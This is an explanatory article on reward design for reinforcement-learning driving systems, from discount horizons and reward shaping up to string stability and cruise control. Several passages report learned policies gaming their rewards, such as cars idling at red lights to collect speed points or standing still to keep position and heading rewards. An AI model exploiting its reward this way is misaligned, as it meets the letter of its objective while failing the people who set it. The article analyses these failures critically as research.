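# Reward design from a single maneuver to a whole transport network

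## Rewards, horizons and the scales of road traffic

Reward design means writing a numerical rule for what an automated system should achieve. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more of it. Nobody shows it the correct action, so what it learns depends heavily on what the rule counts. Road traffic is a convenient place to study reward design because the same second of driving is at once part of a lane change, somebody's journey, the flow on a road and a city's rush hour.

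### Policies, rewards and returns

A car learning to drive in a simulator receives a description of its situation many times a second. This description, called the *state*, can include the car's own speed, the positions of nearby vehicles and the lane markings. The car's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and usually gives a probability for each possible action. After each action, the *reward function* assigns a number to that step.

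A car's reward is normally a sum of several terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, group the terms researchers have tried under safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. A more graded penalty grows as the time to collision shrinks. This is the time left before two vehicles would touch if neither changed course or speed. Progress terms often reward speed or the distance covered in each time step. Comfort terms penalize hard acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

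The car does not try to maximize the reward of each step by itself. It tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards may count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time step t onward, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. For a task with a natural end, such as a drive, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

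The discount factor γ sets the *horizon*, the stretch of future that still affects the return. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so 1/(1 − γ) steps is a rough measure of the horizon. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, or ten seconds, and a reward one minute away keeps only about 0.2% of its value. With γ = 0.9999 the horizon is nearly 17 minutes and the same reward keeps 94%. A difference of less than 0.01 in γ therefore determines whether a car plans for the next lane change or for the journey. The length of the step matters just as much, since γ = 0.99 reaches 100 seconds ahead when steps last one second. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a critical review of 19 publications on learned driving, therefore recommends reporting the discount factor, the duration of a time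 step and the conditions that end a drive along with the reward function.

Averaging each policy's return over many drives gives it a single score, which can be used to rank policies. Knox and colleagues stress that different scoring rules usually produce different rankings, and that even a perfect learning method can do no better than the score it maximizes. The same holds for engineers who use control theory or motion planning without learning, because they minimize a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

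Much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only when the trip ends. A twenty-minute trip contains 12,000 steps of a tenth of a second, and it is hard to work out which of them made the drive good or bad, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Designers are therefore tempted to reward something smaller that happens sooner.

### Four scales of traffic

A fixed set of scales makes it easier to discuss how much smaller and how much sooner. The durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the boundaries between scales are not sharp.

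| Scale | Typical duration | Vehicles | Usual measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver | Seconds | One, plus its immediate neighbors | No collision, adequate gaps, smooth motion |
| Trip | Minutes to hours | One | Arrival, travel time, fuel, comfort |
| Traffic stream | Minutes to a few hours | Tens to thousands on one road | Vehicles per hour, average speed, absence of stop-and-go waves |
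| Network | A rush hour, a day or longer | All vehicles in a city | Total travel time, total emissions |

Traffic psychologists have a similar scheme for the individual driver. John Michon proposed it in 1971 and extended it in 1985, and Schaap (2012), in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*, uses it as the framework for driving-simulator experiments. At the strategic level, the driver chooses the destination, means of transport, route and desired arrival time. The tactical level covers interactions with the road and other road users, such as keeping a distance, taking a turn and changing lanes. The operational level consists of steering and using the pedals. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), an entry in a vocabulary from the British standards body, gives Michon's levels time constants of milliseconds for operational functions, seconds for tactical ones and longer for strategic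 ones. It classifies gap acceptance, deciding whether a space between two cars is big enough to enter, as tactical.

In ordinary driving, the higher of these levels determine the lower ones. The route determines the turn, and the turn determines the steering angle. Michon later allowed for influence in the other direction. A driver who finds a left turn blocked has to choose another route, and a driver struggling to keep the car straight on a slippery road stops thinking about arrival time. Events lasting a few seconds can therefore change the plan for the next half hour, which is one reason it is risky to score those seconds in isolation.

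Michon's operational and tactical levels together correspond to the maneuver in the table, and his strategic level corresponds to the trip. His scheme describes the task of a single driver. Other road users enter at the tactical level, where the driver's job is to interact with them safely, as *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) summarizes it. No level covers the throughput of a motorway or the total delay in a city, because no driver has the task of managing streams or networks, which result from many separate decisions.

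Work on learned driving has largely inherited this single-driver view. Abouelazm and colleagues describe learning systems that choose maneuvers, plan a path, or set steering and acceleration directly, but their four categories of reward all describe how one vehicle drives. Researchers disagree about whether good driving at each of these layers produces good driving overall. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, rejects the assumption that combining modules such as route planning and computer vision will produce it.

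### What fixes the level of a reward

The *level* of a reward is a property of the scoring rule, whereas scale is a property of traffic. A designer sets the level through three separate choices: whose outcomes to count, over what area and time to count them, and which variables to measure them in.

Knox and colleagues list many options for two of these choices, whose interests to count and which variables to measure. Those with a stake in how a car drives include its passengers, the taxi company that may own it, its manufacturer, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and society at large, and the proper weight for each may differ by region. The variables include progress toward the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects outside the car, such as pollution. The remaining choice, area and time,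 depends partly on the discount factor and partly on where and when the designer stops measuring.

The three choices are independent, as the example of one car on a motorway on-ramp shows. Suppose the car can squeeze into a short gap now or ease off and take a longer gap three seconds later. If it squeezes in, it ends up 0.8 seconds behind the car in front, and five drivers behind it have to brake and lose two seconds each. If it waits, nobody brakes and it keeps a gap of two seconds. Either way, it reaches the same red light a few kilometers on. These numbers are invented but plausible. The first row of the table is a natural starting point for a reward, and each later row changes only one of the three choices.

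| Choice that changes | Whose outcomes | Area and time | Variable | Score, short gap now | Score, longer gap later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Merging car | 500 meters around the ramp, 20 seconds | Seconds lost | 0 | −3 |
| Whose outcomes | Merging car and five followers | Same | Same | −10 | −3 |
| Area and time | Merging car | The whole trip | Same | 0 | 0 |
| Variable | Merging car | 500 meters around the ramp, 20 seconds | Seconds by which the gap ahead falls short of two | −1.2 | 0 |

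Under the starting reward, the short gap scores higher. The other option scores higher if the reward also counts the following cars, or if it measures the gap instead of the delay. If the reward covers the whole trip, the two options score the same, because the car loses its three-second gain at the red light.

People are most likely to misread the third row. A longer horizon makes the reward more responsible toward the merging car's own passengers, but however long it is, it leaves out the five drivers behind, because the reward still counts only one car. A designer who wants to count their delay has to add it to the sum. If the designer also widens the area, the sum begins to include drivers half a kilometer back who brake for a slowdown whose cause they never see.

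A reward also need not be at the same level as the actions it scores. For example, a car that controls only its own steering and acceleration can have the average speed of all vehicles on the motorway as its reward, which is a traffic-stream reward for maneuver-level actions.

A *local reward* scores one vehicle or one traffic signal. The *global objective* measures how the whole system performs, for instance by the total time all drivers in a city spend traveling during the morning rush. What counts as the whole system is a choice. A motorway operator may treat the flow on that motorway as the global objective, but for the surrounding city the same measure is local, because it omits the side streets drivers divert to when the motorway backs up.

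### How a good score at one level becomes a bad result at another

A reward may cover too short a time, so that a car rewarded for completing an overtaking maneuver passes a truck but misses its exit. It may also leave out other people, as when a merging car gains three seconds but delays the drivers behind it by ten. Or it may cause problems when everyone follows it at once. A shortcut that saves one driver five minutes jams when every navigation app recommends it.

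Imagining different traffic conditions helps to tell these problems apart. With no other traffic, the car that overtakes a parked truck can still miss its exit, so the fault lies in the horizon. With other drivers present but only one car learning, the harm to the drivers behind the merge appears. The jam on the shortcut appears only when many vehicles adopt the same rule, and it hurts the drivers who adopted it, even though each correctly estimated the travel time when choosing. In practice the last two problems often occur together, since each car on a crowded shortcut also delays the others.

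A reward can cover the right people, period and variables and still make a car drive badly because it weighs them wrongly. Abouelazm and colleagues, drawing on Knox's group, describe a car with an obstacle blocking its path. Suppose the car loses one point for each second and 60 points for a collision, which ends the drive. If the wait will exceed a minute, crashing scores better than waiting. The reward already counts both outcomes that matter, the delay and the crash, so a larger collision penalty fixes this particular case. In the merge, putting more weight on the merging car's own lost seconds does not help, because the reward still leaves out the seconds that other drivers lose.

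Omitting an outcome is formally the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the distinction between a wrong weight and a wrong level is partly a matter of notation. The distinction is still useful because the two errors need different fixes. A designer can correct a weight by choosing a new number for something already measured, but correcting the level often requires a new measurement. For example, a car on a ramp cannot directly observe how much it has delayed a driver half a kilometer behind.

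The reward may also be sound but the policy poor, because the car has not learned to obtain a high return. Knox and colleagues observe that designers commonly judge a reward function by how a car trained on it behaves, which does not separate faults in the reward from faults in the learning. They recommend a check that needs no training, which is to compute the returns of two drives when people agree that one is better. If the worse drive gets the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the better drive gets the higher return but the trained car still produces the worse one, the learning is the first thing to check.

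People show the same failure of learning. Schaap describes a 1991 study in which Duncan, Williams and Brown compared novice, experienced and expert drivers. The novices, who had been driving for less than a year, were more likely than the others to brake at a safe distance from an intersection, and they left a more appropriate gap to the car in front. The researchers' explanation was that mistakes on the road too rarely have consequences for drivers to learn from them, since a driver can follow too closely every day for years and never hit anything. Experienced drivers surely regard a collision as very bad, but they have one too rarely for it to correct the habit. A learning car faces the same difficulty with any penalty it receives only once in many thousands of drives.

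## A reward for one maneuver and the trip it belongs to

A car can fail its passengers without affecting anyone else on the road. For example, suppose a solid line divides the two lanes of an empty motorway. The left lane is smoother, and a car that moves into it collects 0.5 points of comfort reward within a second. The right lane leads to the car's exit, one minute ahead, where it collects 100 points for arriving. Once in the left lane, the car cannot cross back, so it misses the exit.

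Any passenger would choose the right lane, but the car's choice depends on the discount factor γ. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.99, a reward 600 steps away keeps 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24% of its value. At the moment of the lane change, the 100 points for arriving are worth 0.24 points, less than half the reward from the smooth surface, so a car that has learned perfectly moves left. If the line began ten seconds further on, with the exit 50 seconds away, arriving would be worth 0.66 points and the same car would stay right. At γ = 0.9999, arriving is worth 94 points, and the car stays right in both cases.

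Raising the arrival reward instead works only over short distances. To outweigh half a point of comfort, the reward must be about 208 points for an exit one minute away, about 86,000 at two minutes, and about six trillion at five.

Published studies have used very different horizons, often without reporting them. Knox and colleagues collected the time steps and discount factors of ten driving studies, largely by writing to the researchers. The last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic for five of those studies. Some of the tasks last less than a minute, so these values are for comparing horizons and do not describe actual drives.

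| Driving task | Time step | Discount factor | Weight of a reward 60 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 1/30 second | 0.99 | 0.000001% |
| City driving with turn commands | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 | Practically zero |
| Roundabout | 0.4 seconds | 0.99 | 22% |
| Choosing when to change lanes | 2 seconds | 0.99 | 74% |
| Driving through a crowd | 0.1 seconds | 1 | 100% |

What happens a minute from now depends on hundreds of later actions and a good deal of chance, so learning is steadier when discounting gives such outcomes little weight. Knox and colleagues therefore treat the discount factor as an aid to learning and leave it out when they judge a reward function.

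### Rewards along the way

Designers who cannot make a car look far ahead often use *reward shaping*. The car receives the true reward, which measures the outcomes people want, plus a shaping reward for behavior that the designers expect to lead to those outcomes.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and judged that 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the center of the lane, pass other vehicles, keep the steering wheel straight or avoid changing lanes. These reasonable habits can make driving worse in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is weaving. One team that trained a car for a racing game rewarded it for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that the car stayed there even though this was not the fastest line.

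True rewards can also conflict with each other, as fuel and collision terms do when a car has to burn fuel to accelerate out of danger. But people care about fuel as well as safety, so if the weights are right, a car that gives up a little fuel for safety has improved the drive as a whole. Nobody wants lane-centering for its own sake, so a car that sacrifices something else for better centering gets a higher return but makes the drive worse.

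Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 shaped rewards in detail. None of the eight papers stated which terms were the goal and which were hints, and only two acknowledged any shaping. This makes it even harder to tell whether a fault lies in the reward or in the learning.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A safe way to give hints has existed since the 1990s. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. The designer can choose any function, for instance one that rises as the car nears its destination. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

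F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy with this extra reward is also the best policy without it. The reason becomes visible when one adds up the extra rewards over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, discounting each as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative fields in physics. Gravity is one example, since a hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no net height, whatever the path.

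All policies start from the same state, so −Φ(s₀) shifts their returns by the same amount and cannot change their ranking. Drives can end in different states, though, so the final state's potential could change the ranking unless it is set to zero wherever a drive can end.

Take a ten-kilometer trip without discounting, and let the potential be minus the number of kilometers left. The car gains a point for each kilometer toward its destination and loses one for each kilometer away from it, so driving in circles earns nothing. A car that arrives has collected ten points. A car that crashes halfway has collected five, and it receives five more on its last step because the potential rises from −5 to 0. A car that stays parked at the start also receives ten points when its time runs out, so the shaping favors none of the three outcomes. The true reward has to make the crash the worst of them.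 If the designer leaves out the change in potential on the last step, the crash earns five points more than parking.

An ordinary bonus does not cancel in this way. Suppose a car receives 0.1 points for every step it spends in the center of the lane. Without discounting, idling there for an extra minute earns 60 points, and a long enough wait outweighs any fixed reward for arriving. The potential-based version would give the car 0.1 points when it enters the center and take them back when it leaves. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. A lane-center bonus may be harmless on a straight, empty road, but there is no general guarantee that it will be.

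Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to understand the safe form. Many learning methods keep a running estimate of how much return each action will bring. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but adds the potential to its initial estimates. The shaping therefore acts as an initial hint that experience can override.

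Potential-based shaping cannot make the best policy on the divided motorway take the car to its exit. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for a given discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 that policy is to move left and miss the exit. Shaping may help the car learn this policy faster, but to get the car to its exit, the designer has to lengthen the horizon or alter the true reward.

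According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler, direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

To check reward functions, Knox and colleagues compared the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers they studied in detail, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return. One of the seven concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

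According to a reconstruction by Knox's group, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave the car one point for each meter of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducted two points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage. On a one-kilometer route, parking scores 0, arriving scores 1,003, and crashing after 500 meters scores 501. Crashing scores higher than parking because the car keeps the points it earned before the crash.

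Getting this order right is a low bar, since a reward can rank a crash below parking and still tolerate a great many crashes. To measure how many, Knox and colleagues look for the *indifference point*, the share p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. With G for the return of each drive,

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and therefore

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)]

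There are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens halfway through a trip. The distance per collision at the indifference point is then

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose arriving scores 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −900, on a trip of 10 km. Then p = 900/1,000 = 0.9. The car completes nine trips for each crash and drives another half trip, on average, before crashing, so the indifference point is 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per collision. A car that crashes once every 100 km therefore scores better than a parked one, even though the crash penalty is nine times the reward for arriving and a commuter in such a car would crash about once a week. The indifference point also depends on trip length. With the same scores and trips of 1 km, it falls to 9.5 km per collision.

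Only two of the nine rewards scored the crash below parking, and neither was strict. One, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1 and a car that waits out its 20-second limit −1, so p is 0.835. A car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores better on average than one that stays put. If only the time limit changes, from 20 to 60 seconds, the score for waiting falls to −3 and p to 0.65, so a car can crash on about one crossing in three and still score about as well as one that waits. The rule for ending a drive thus affects how much risk the car should take, even though it isn't one of the reward terms.

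For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions, including a rough figure for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds based on a 37-fold increase in crash risk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, for driving through a crowd, had an indifference point of about 1 km per collision, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate estimated for the drunk teenagers.

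The comparison is uneven because the crowd task took place on maps 40 meters across, whereas human drivers cover many easy kilometers on open roads, and some minor collisions go unreported to the police. The paper describes the human figures as very rough bounds. These differences explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 2,000.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. The factor of 2,000 puts the drunk teenager at about 2,000 km per collision, and in the ten-kilometer example a crash has to score about −20,000 to require that distance between collisions. The main objection, which Knox and colleagues raise themselves, is that heavy penalties can teach a car not to move. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −9,950 points per trip under this penalty, while a parked car scores 0. Staying parked scores better, so the car learns not to drive and never gets the practice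 that would make it safe. With a crash at −50, the same beginner averages 25 points per trip and keeps driving.

They reply that the car can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or that the designer can begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the second case, the small penalty is temporary shaping, and the final goal stays the same. A small penalty also has less effect as the car gets better. At −50, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred can gain only 1.5 points per trip by eliminating crashes, so a slight gain elsewhere could outweigh that improvement. Their argument is sound, but they left it to later work to show that cars can learn this way.

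### Paying for the route

The most direct recent challenge to shaped driving rewards comes from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*. They built a reward around a single quantity, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each time step:

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

Here RCₜ is the percentage completed during step t, and ∏pₜ is the product of several penalty factors between 0 and 1. For instance, a car driving 4 km/h over the speed limit keeps half of its progress reward, and a car on the wrong side of the road keeps none. Collisions, red-light violations and other major errors end the drive. T is a final deduction of one point for a collision or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

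The route-completion reward was compared with the reward of Roach, an earlier system that adds up separate terms for the right speed, position and heading. At a red light the right speed is zero, so under Roach's reward a stationary car collects the full speed reward at no risk. Traffic lights in the simulator are red most of the time, and some cars learned to stand still through the green light and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this later in training but still slowed down as they approached a green light. The route-completion reward gives at most 100 points per route, and waiting earns none.

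Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with the same learning algorithm and varied the *mini-batch*, the number of recorded steps used in each policy update. They scored the cars on 36 routes of one to two kilometers. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
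|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With smaller batches, the hints helped, as their designers intended. With larger ones, cars trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, collecting points for position and heading while giving up those for speed. The paper's hypothesis is that larger batches smooth the learning process and make such dead ends harder to leave. Large batches are useful because they allow many simulators to run in parallel. With 300 million steps of experience, the route-completion car scored 64, against 22 for the original Roach. Much of that gap comes from the new car's wider view of the road and 30 times as much experience, rather than from its reward. A planner with hand-written rules, some of them specific to the test scenarios, still scored higher, at 73.

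The route-completion reward fixes the shaping but not the attitude to risk. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the same test as the seven from the earlier review. Jaeger and colleagues accept the earlier objection to heavy penalties and keep the deduction small so that a beginner does not lose points by starting to drive. A car still has good reason to avoid a crash, because it would forfeit the rest of the route, but no crash rate, however high, would make parking the better choice.

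Rewarding each part of the route equally has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues had pointed out for progress rewards in general. A taxi that always stops halfway receives the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the others, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

A reward for the whole route also doesn't give the car a whole-route horizon. The training used γ = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, as on the divided motorway. One of the car's two main failures is missing motorway exits, but the evidence points to a change in the route display as the cause, rather than the discount factor. The researchers had stopped displaying the planned route outside intersections so that the car could choose its own lane. Wrong turns, previously absent, appeared with that change, while the reward and the discount factor stayed the same.

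The same reward had to be changed for nuPlan, a simulator whose scenes always last 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early had no remaining reward to lose, and the trained cars drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues moved 60 of the 100 points into a bonus for surviving each time step. This also happens to correct the ranking of parked and crashed cars, since a parked car now scores 60 and a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene scores about 50.

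Several driving systems from 2026 still combine a trip-level goal with shaped terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a bonus for finishing the route with terms for forward distance, speed and closeness to the lane center. *CORAL* (2026) combines progress, route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules, and changes their weights over five stages of training. This is similar to gradually raising the collision penalty, but it applies to every term. A cleaner comparison needs two cars that differ only in their reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) comes close. It trains identical networks on a simple reward, which covers reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and on a complex one that adds comfort, lane position and speed. But the collision coefficient is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3.0 in the complex one,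 so the comparison mixes the effect of the extra terms with that of a heavier penalty.

Other new systems score much shorter stretches of driving. On one benchmark, *FactorDrive* (2026) rewards a planned path of eight points covering four seconds. The composite score it uses, which is also the main training objective in *STEER* (2026), combines safety, staying on the drivable area and progress along the route. Four seconds are enough to judge most of a lane change, but on the divided motorway both lanes run side by side for another minute. Unless the planned route specifies the lane, a car in the wrong one makes as much progress as a car in the right one until it passes the exit.

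## What a single car's reward omits about the cars behind it

In the motorway merge, the car's reward left out the delay to five other drivers even with a longer horizon. Economists call such a delay an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that the decision maker's own reward omits. A car merges only occasionally, but it follows other cars for much of a trip, and the driver behind has to respond whenever it changes speed.

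The usual reward terms for gap, comfort and speed depend only on the car itself and the one ahead. A car that brakes too hard gets the same penalty whether it has fifty cars behind it or none. A car that absorbs a disturbance gets no reward for reducing how much the cars behind it have to brake.

### How a small dip grows

A car that keeps a *time gap* of one second follows at the distance it covers in one second. If the car ahead slows by 3 meters per second and stays at the new speed, the follower's target distance shrinks by 3 meters. A follower that responds two seconds late closes in by 6 meters. To regain the extra 3 meters, it must drive slower than its leader for a while, so the next car in line faces a larger drop in speed than the original one. A follower that responds within half a second closes in by at most 1.5 meters, so it is still farther back than its target distance.

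A line of cars is *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one car to the next. Let g be the *amplification factor*, the size of a car's dip in speed divided by the size of its leader's. If g is the same for every car, a dip of size d becomes d × gⁿ after n cars, so string stability requires g ≤ 1. After twenty cars, a dip of 1 km/h grows to about 6.7 km/h if g = 1.1 and shrinks to about 0.12 km/h if g = 0.9. With g = 1.1, the first follower slows by only 0.1 km/h more than its leader, which no passenger would notice.

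Real disturbances mix slow and fast fluctuations, and a car may damp some while amplifying others, so the condition has to hold at every frequency. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, describe small deviations from steady driving with three coefficients:

acceleration = a × (deviation in gap) + b × (deviation in own speed) + c × (deviation in leader's speed)

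Here a is positive and b is negative. For an oscillation of angular frequency ω, this gives

g² = (a² + c²ω²) / [(a − ω²)² + b²ω²]

Requiring g² ≤ 1, multiplying out and dividing by ω² leaves b² − c² − 2a + ω² ≥ 0. The slowest oscillations, with ω near zero, are the hardest to damp, so the condition for string stability is

b² − c² ≥ 2a

A car that adjusts its speed only to the gap ahead, ignoring its leader's speed, meets this condition if its time gap is at least twice its adjustment time. If it takes one second to adjust, it needs a gap of at least two seconds.

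Stability is much easier to achieve for a single car than for a line of cars. As long as a is positive and b is negative, the car eventually settles at the right gap behind a steady leader, whatever the value of c. A controller can therefore score well on a reward based on the car's own gap even if it amplifies every slow fluctuation from the car ahead.

### Two experiments on a ring

People amplify disturbances too. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a single-lane ring. The circuit was 230 meters long and the drivers' steady speed was 30 km/h, according to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* in the maths magazine Plus. Each car therefore had about 10.5 meters of road, including its own length. Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave of braking developed and traveled backward around the ring, forcing some cars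 almost to a stop while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009), which uses detailed data from such a circuit test, reports that the jam emerged after roughly ten minutes of even flow.

The jam on the ring came from drivers who were each trying to keep moving behind the car in front. There was no on-ramp, lane closure or slow truck to cause it.

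In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the test on a 260-meter ring with 21 or 22 cars and, once a wave had formed, changed how one car drove. They told the other drivers to drive as in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the wave themselves.

The team tried three ways of controlling the one car. In the first, a program held a speed that an outside observer chose and slowed down only when safety required it. In the second, a trained driver did the same by hand. In the third, a program averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and needed no outside help. The table compares traffic on the whole ring during the first wave with the best period under control.

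| Control of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, speed chosen from outside | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver, speed chosen from outside | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Program, own measurements only | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

The results depended closely on the chosen speed. At 7.5 meters per second, the first program almost exactly matched the average speed of traffic and rarely had to slow down. At 8.0, it kept catching up with the car ahead, and the wave came back. A reward for the controlled car's own speed would favor the higher setting, at least until the braking began.

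The experiment is good evidence that one car can damp a wave, and fuel use and hard braking fell sharply in all three runs. It is not good evidence that damping a wave gets more cars through. The 14% gain in throughput compares two periods of less than a minute each, and the ring carried even more cars per hour after the researchers switched the program off, although the wave returned. In the third run, the ring carried 2,160 vehicles per hour in smooth traffic before the wave formed, but only 1,711 while the program controlled the car.

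### Cruise control on real roads

Many new cars already have *adaptive cruise control*, which adjusts the car's speed to hold a driver-selected gap to the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car ran through set changes of speed while each test car followed with cruise control on. Manufacturers do not publish their controllers, so the researchers fitted a car-following model to the recordings. In the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable at both their closest and widest gap settings.

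The team then lined up seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph, all on the closest setting, and slowed the lead car to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before it. The seventh dropped below 25 mph, so its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 to 25 mph, or by about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph, so it probably understates the problem.

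The fitted numbers show how far these cars were from stability. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) gives the condition for this type of model, leaving out sensor delay, as

k₂h + ½k₁h² ≥ 1

where h is the time gap, k₁ the strength of the response to an error in the gap and k₂ the strength of the response to a difference in speed. For the car in the line test, the left side is about 0.29 at the closest setting, with a gap of 0.8 seconds. At the widest setting, the gap is 2.1 seconds but the left side rises only to 0.37, because the car also responds more weakly. If it kept the stronger response of the closest setting, it would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds, and its sensor delay of nearly a second raises that further.

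*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) tested a single 2015 car and found that an unstable system could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. The researchers who ran the seven-car test also caution that cruise control might amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, but they left that comparison for later work. Korbmacher and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their review concludes that commercial systems often do worse than people, and cites measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. They blame manufacturers for putting comfort and smooth driving first, which makes the car slow to respond. This explanation fits the measurements, but it remains an inference about what the manufacturers wanted because the controllers are secret.

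Newer cars can have the same trouble. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 test of three cars with advanced driver assistance, driven for about 3,000 km in Germany. One of them could not hold a constant speed even when the car ahead did. Its speed swung by about 0.9 meters per second either side of the average every 27 seconds. In a simulation, removing the swings cut the car's fuel use by only about 1%, which its owner would hardly notice. The researchers also simulated lines of cruise-control cars behind a leader with the same swings. Average acceleration, a rough measure of discomfort and wasted energy, rose by 50% in a line of five cars and by 111% in a line of twenty. The simulation may overstate the effect, since manufacturers probably make their cars ignore very small changes in the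 leader's speed. On the road, however, the car behind the oscillating one failed to damp the swings.

Giving cars better information can remove the instability without requiring a large gap between them. Korbmacher and colleagues report a 2014 test in which four cars were unstable with ordinary cruise control but stable when they could exchange data by radio. They doubt that such communication will be widespread soon.

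### What the ring leaves out

A ring has one lane, no entrances or exits, and no choice of route. The number of cars on it is fixed, so smoother traffic cannot attract more drivers. On roads with several lanes, lane changes can start waves or damp them by opening gaps in the lane a car has left. Route choice can reverse the result. Mehr and Horowitz (2019) prove in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* that replacing ordinary cars with automated ones that follow more closely can increase total delay in some networks when all drivers pick their own fastest route.

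On the ring, a disturbance also returns to the car that caused it, because the wave travels backward through the other cars and reaches that car from the front. All cars on a ring must have nearly the same average speed over time, so a car that speeds up the whole ring shares in the gain. Even a selfish reward with a long enough horizon would therefore count part of the harm or benefit. On an open road, the wave never returns to the car, so the externality is larger than in the experiment.

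Some evidence comes from outside the ring. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single controlled car reduced speed oscillations in dense traffic on a four-lane motorway near Nashville, as part of a trial with 100 automated vehicles. Other cars there could change lanes, which raises the main practical objection to smoothing.

### Who pays for the gap

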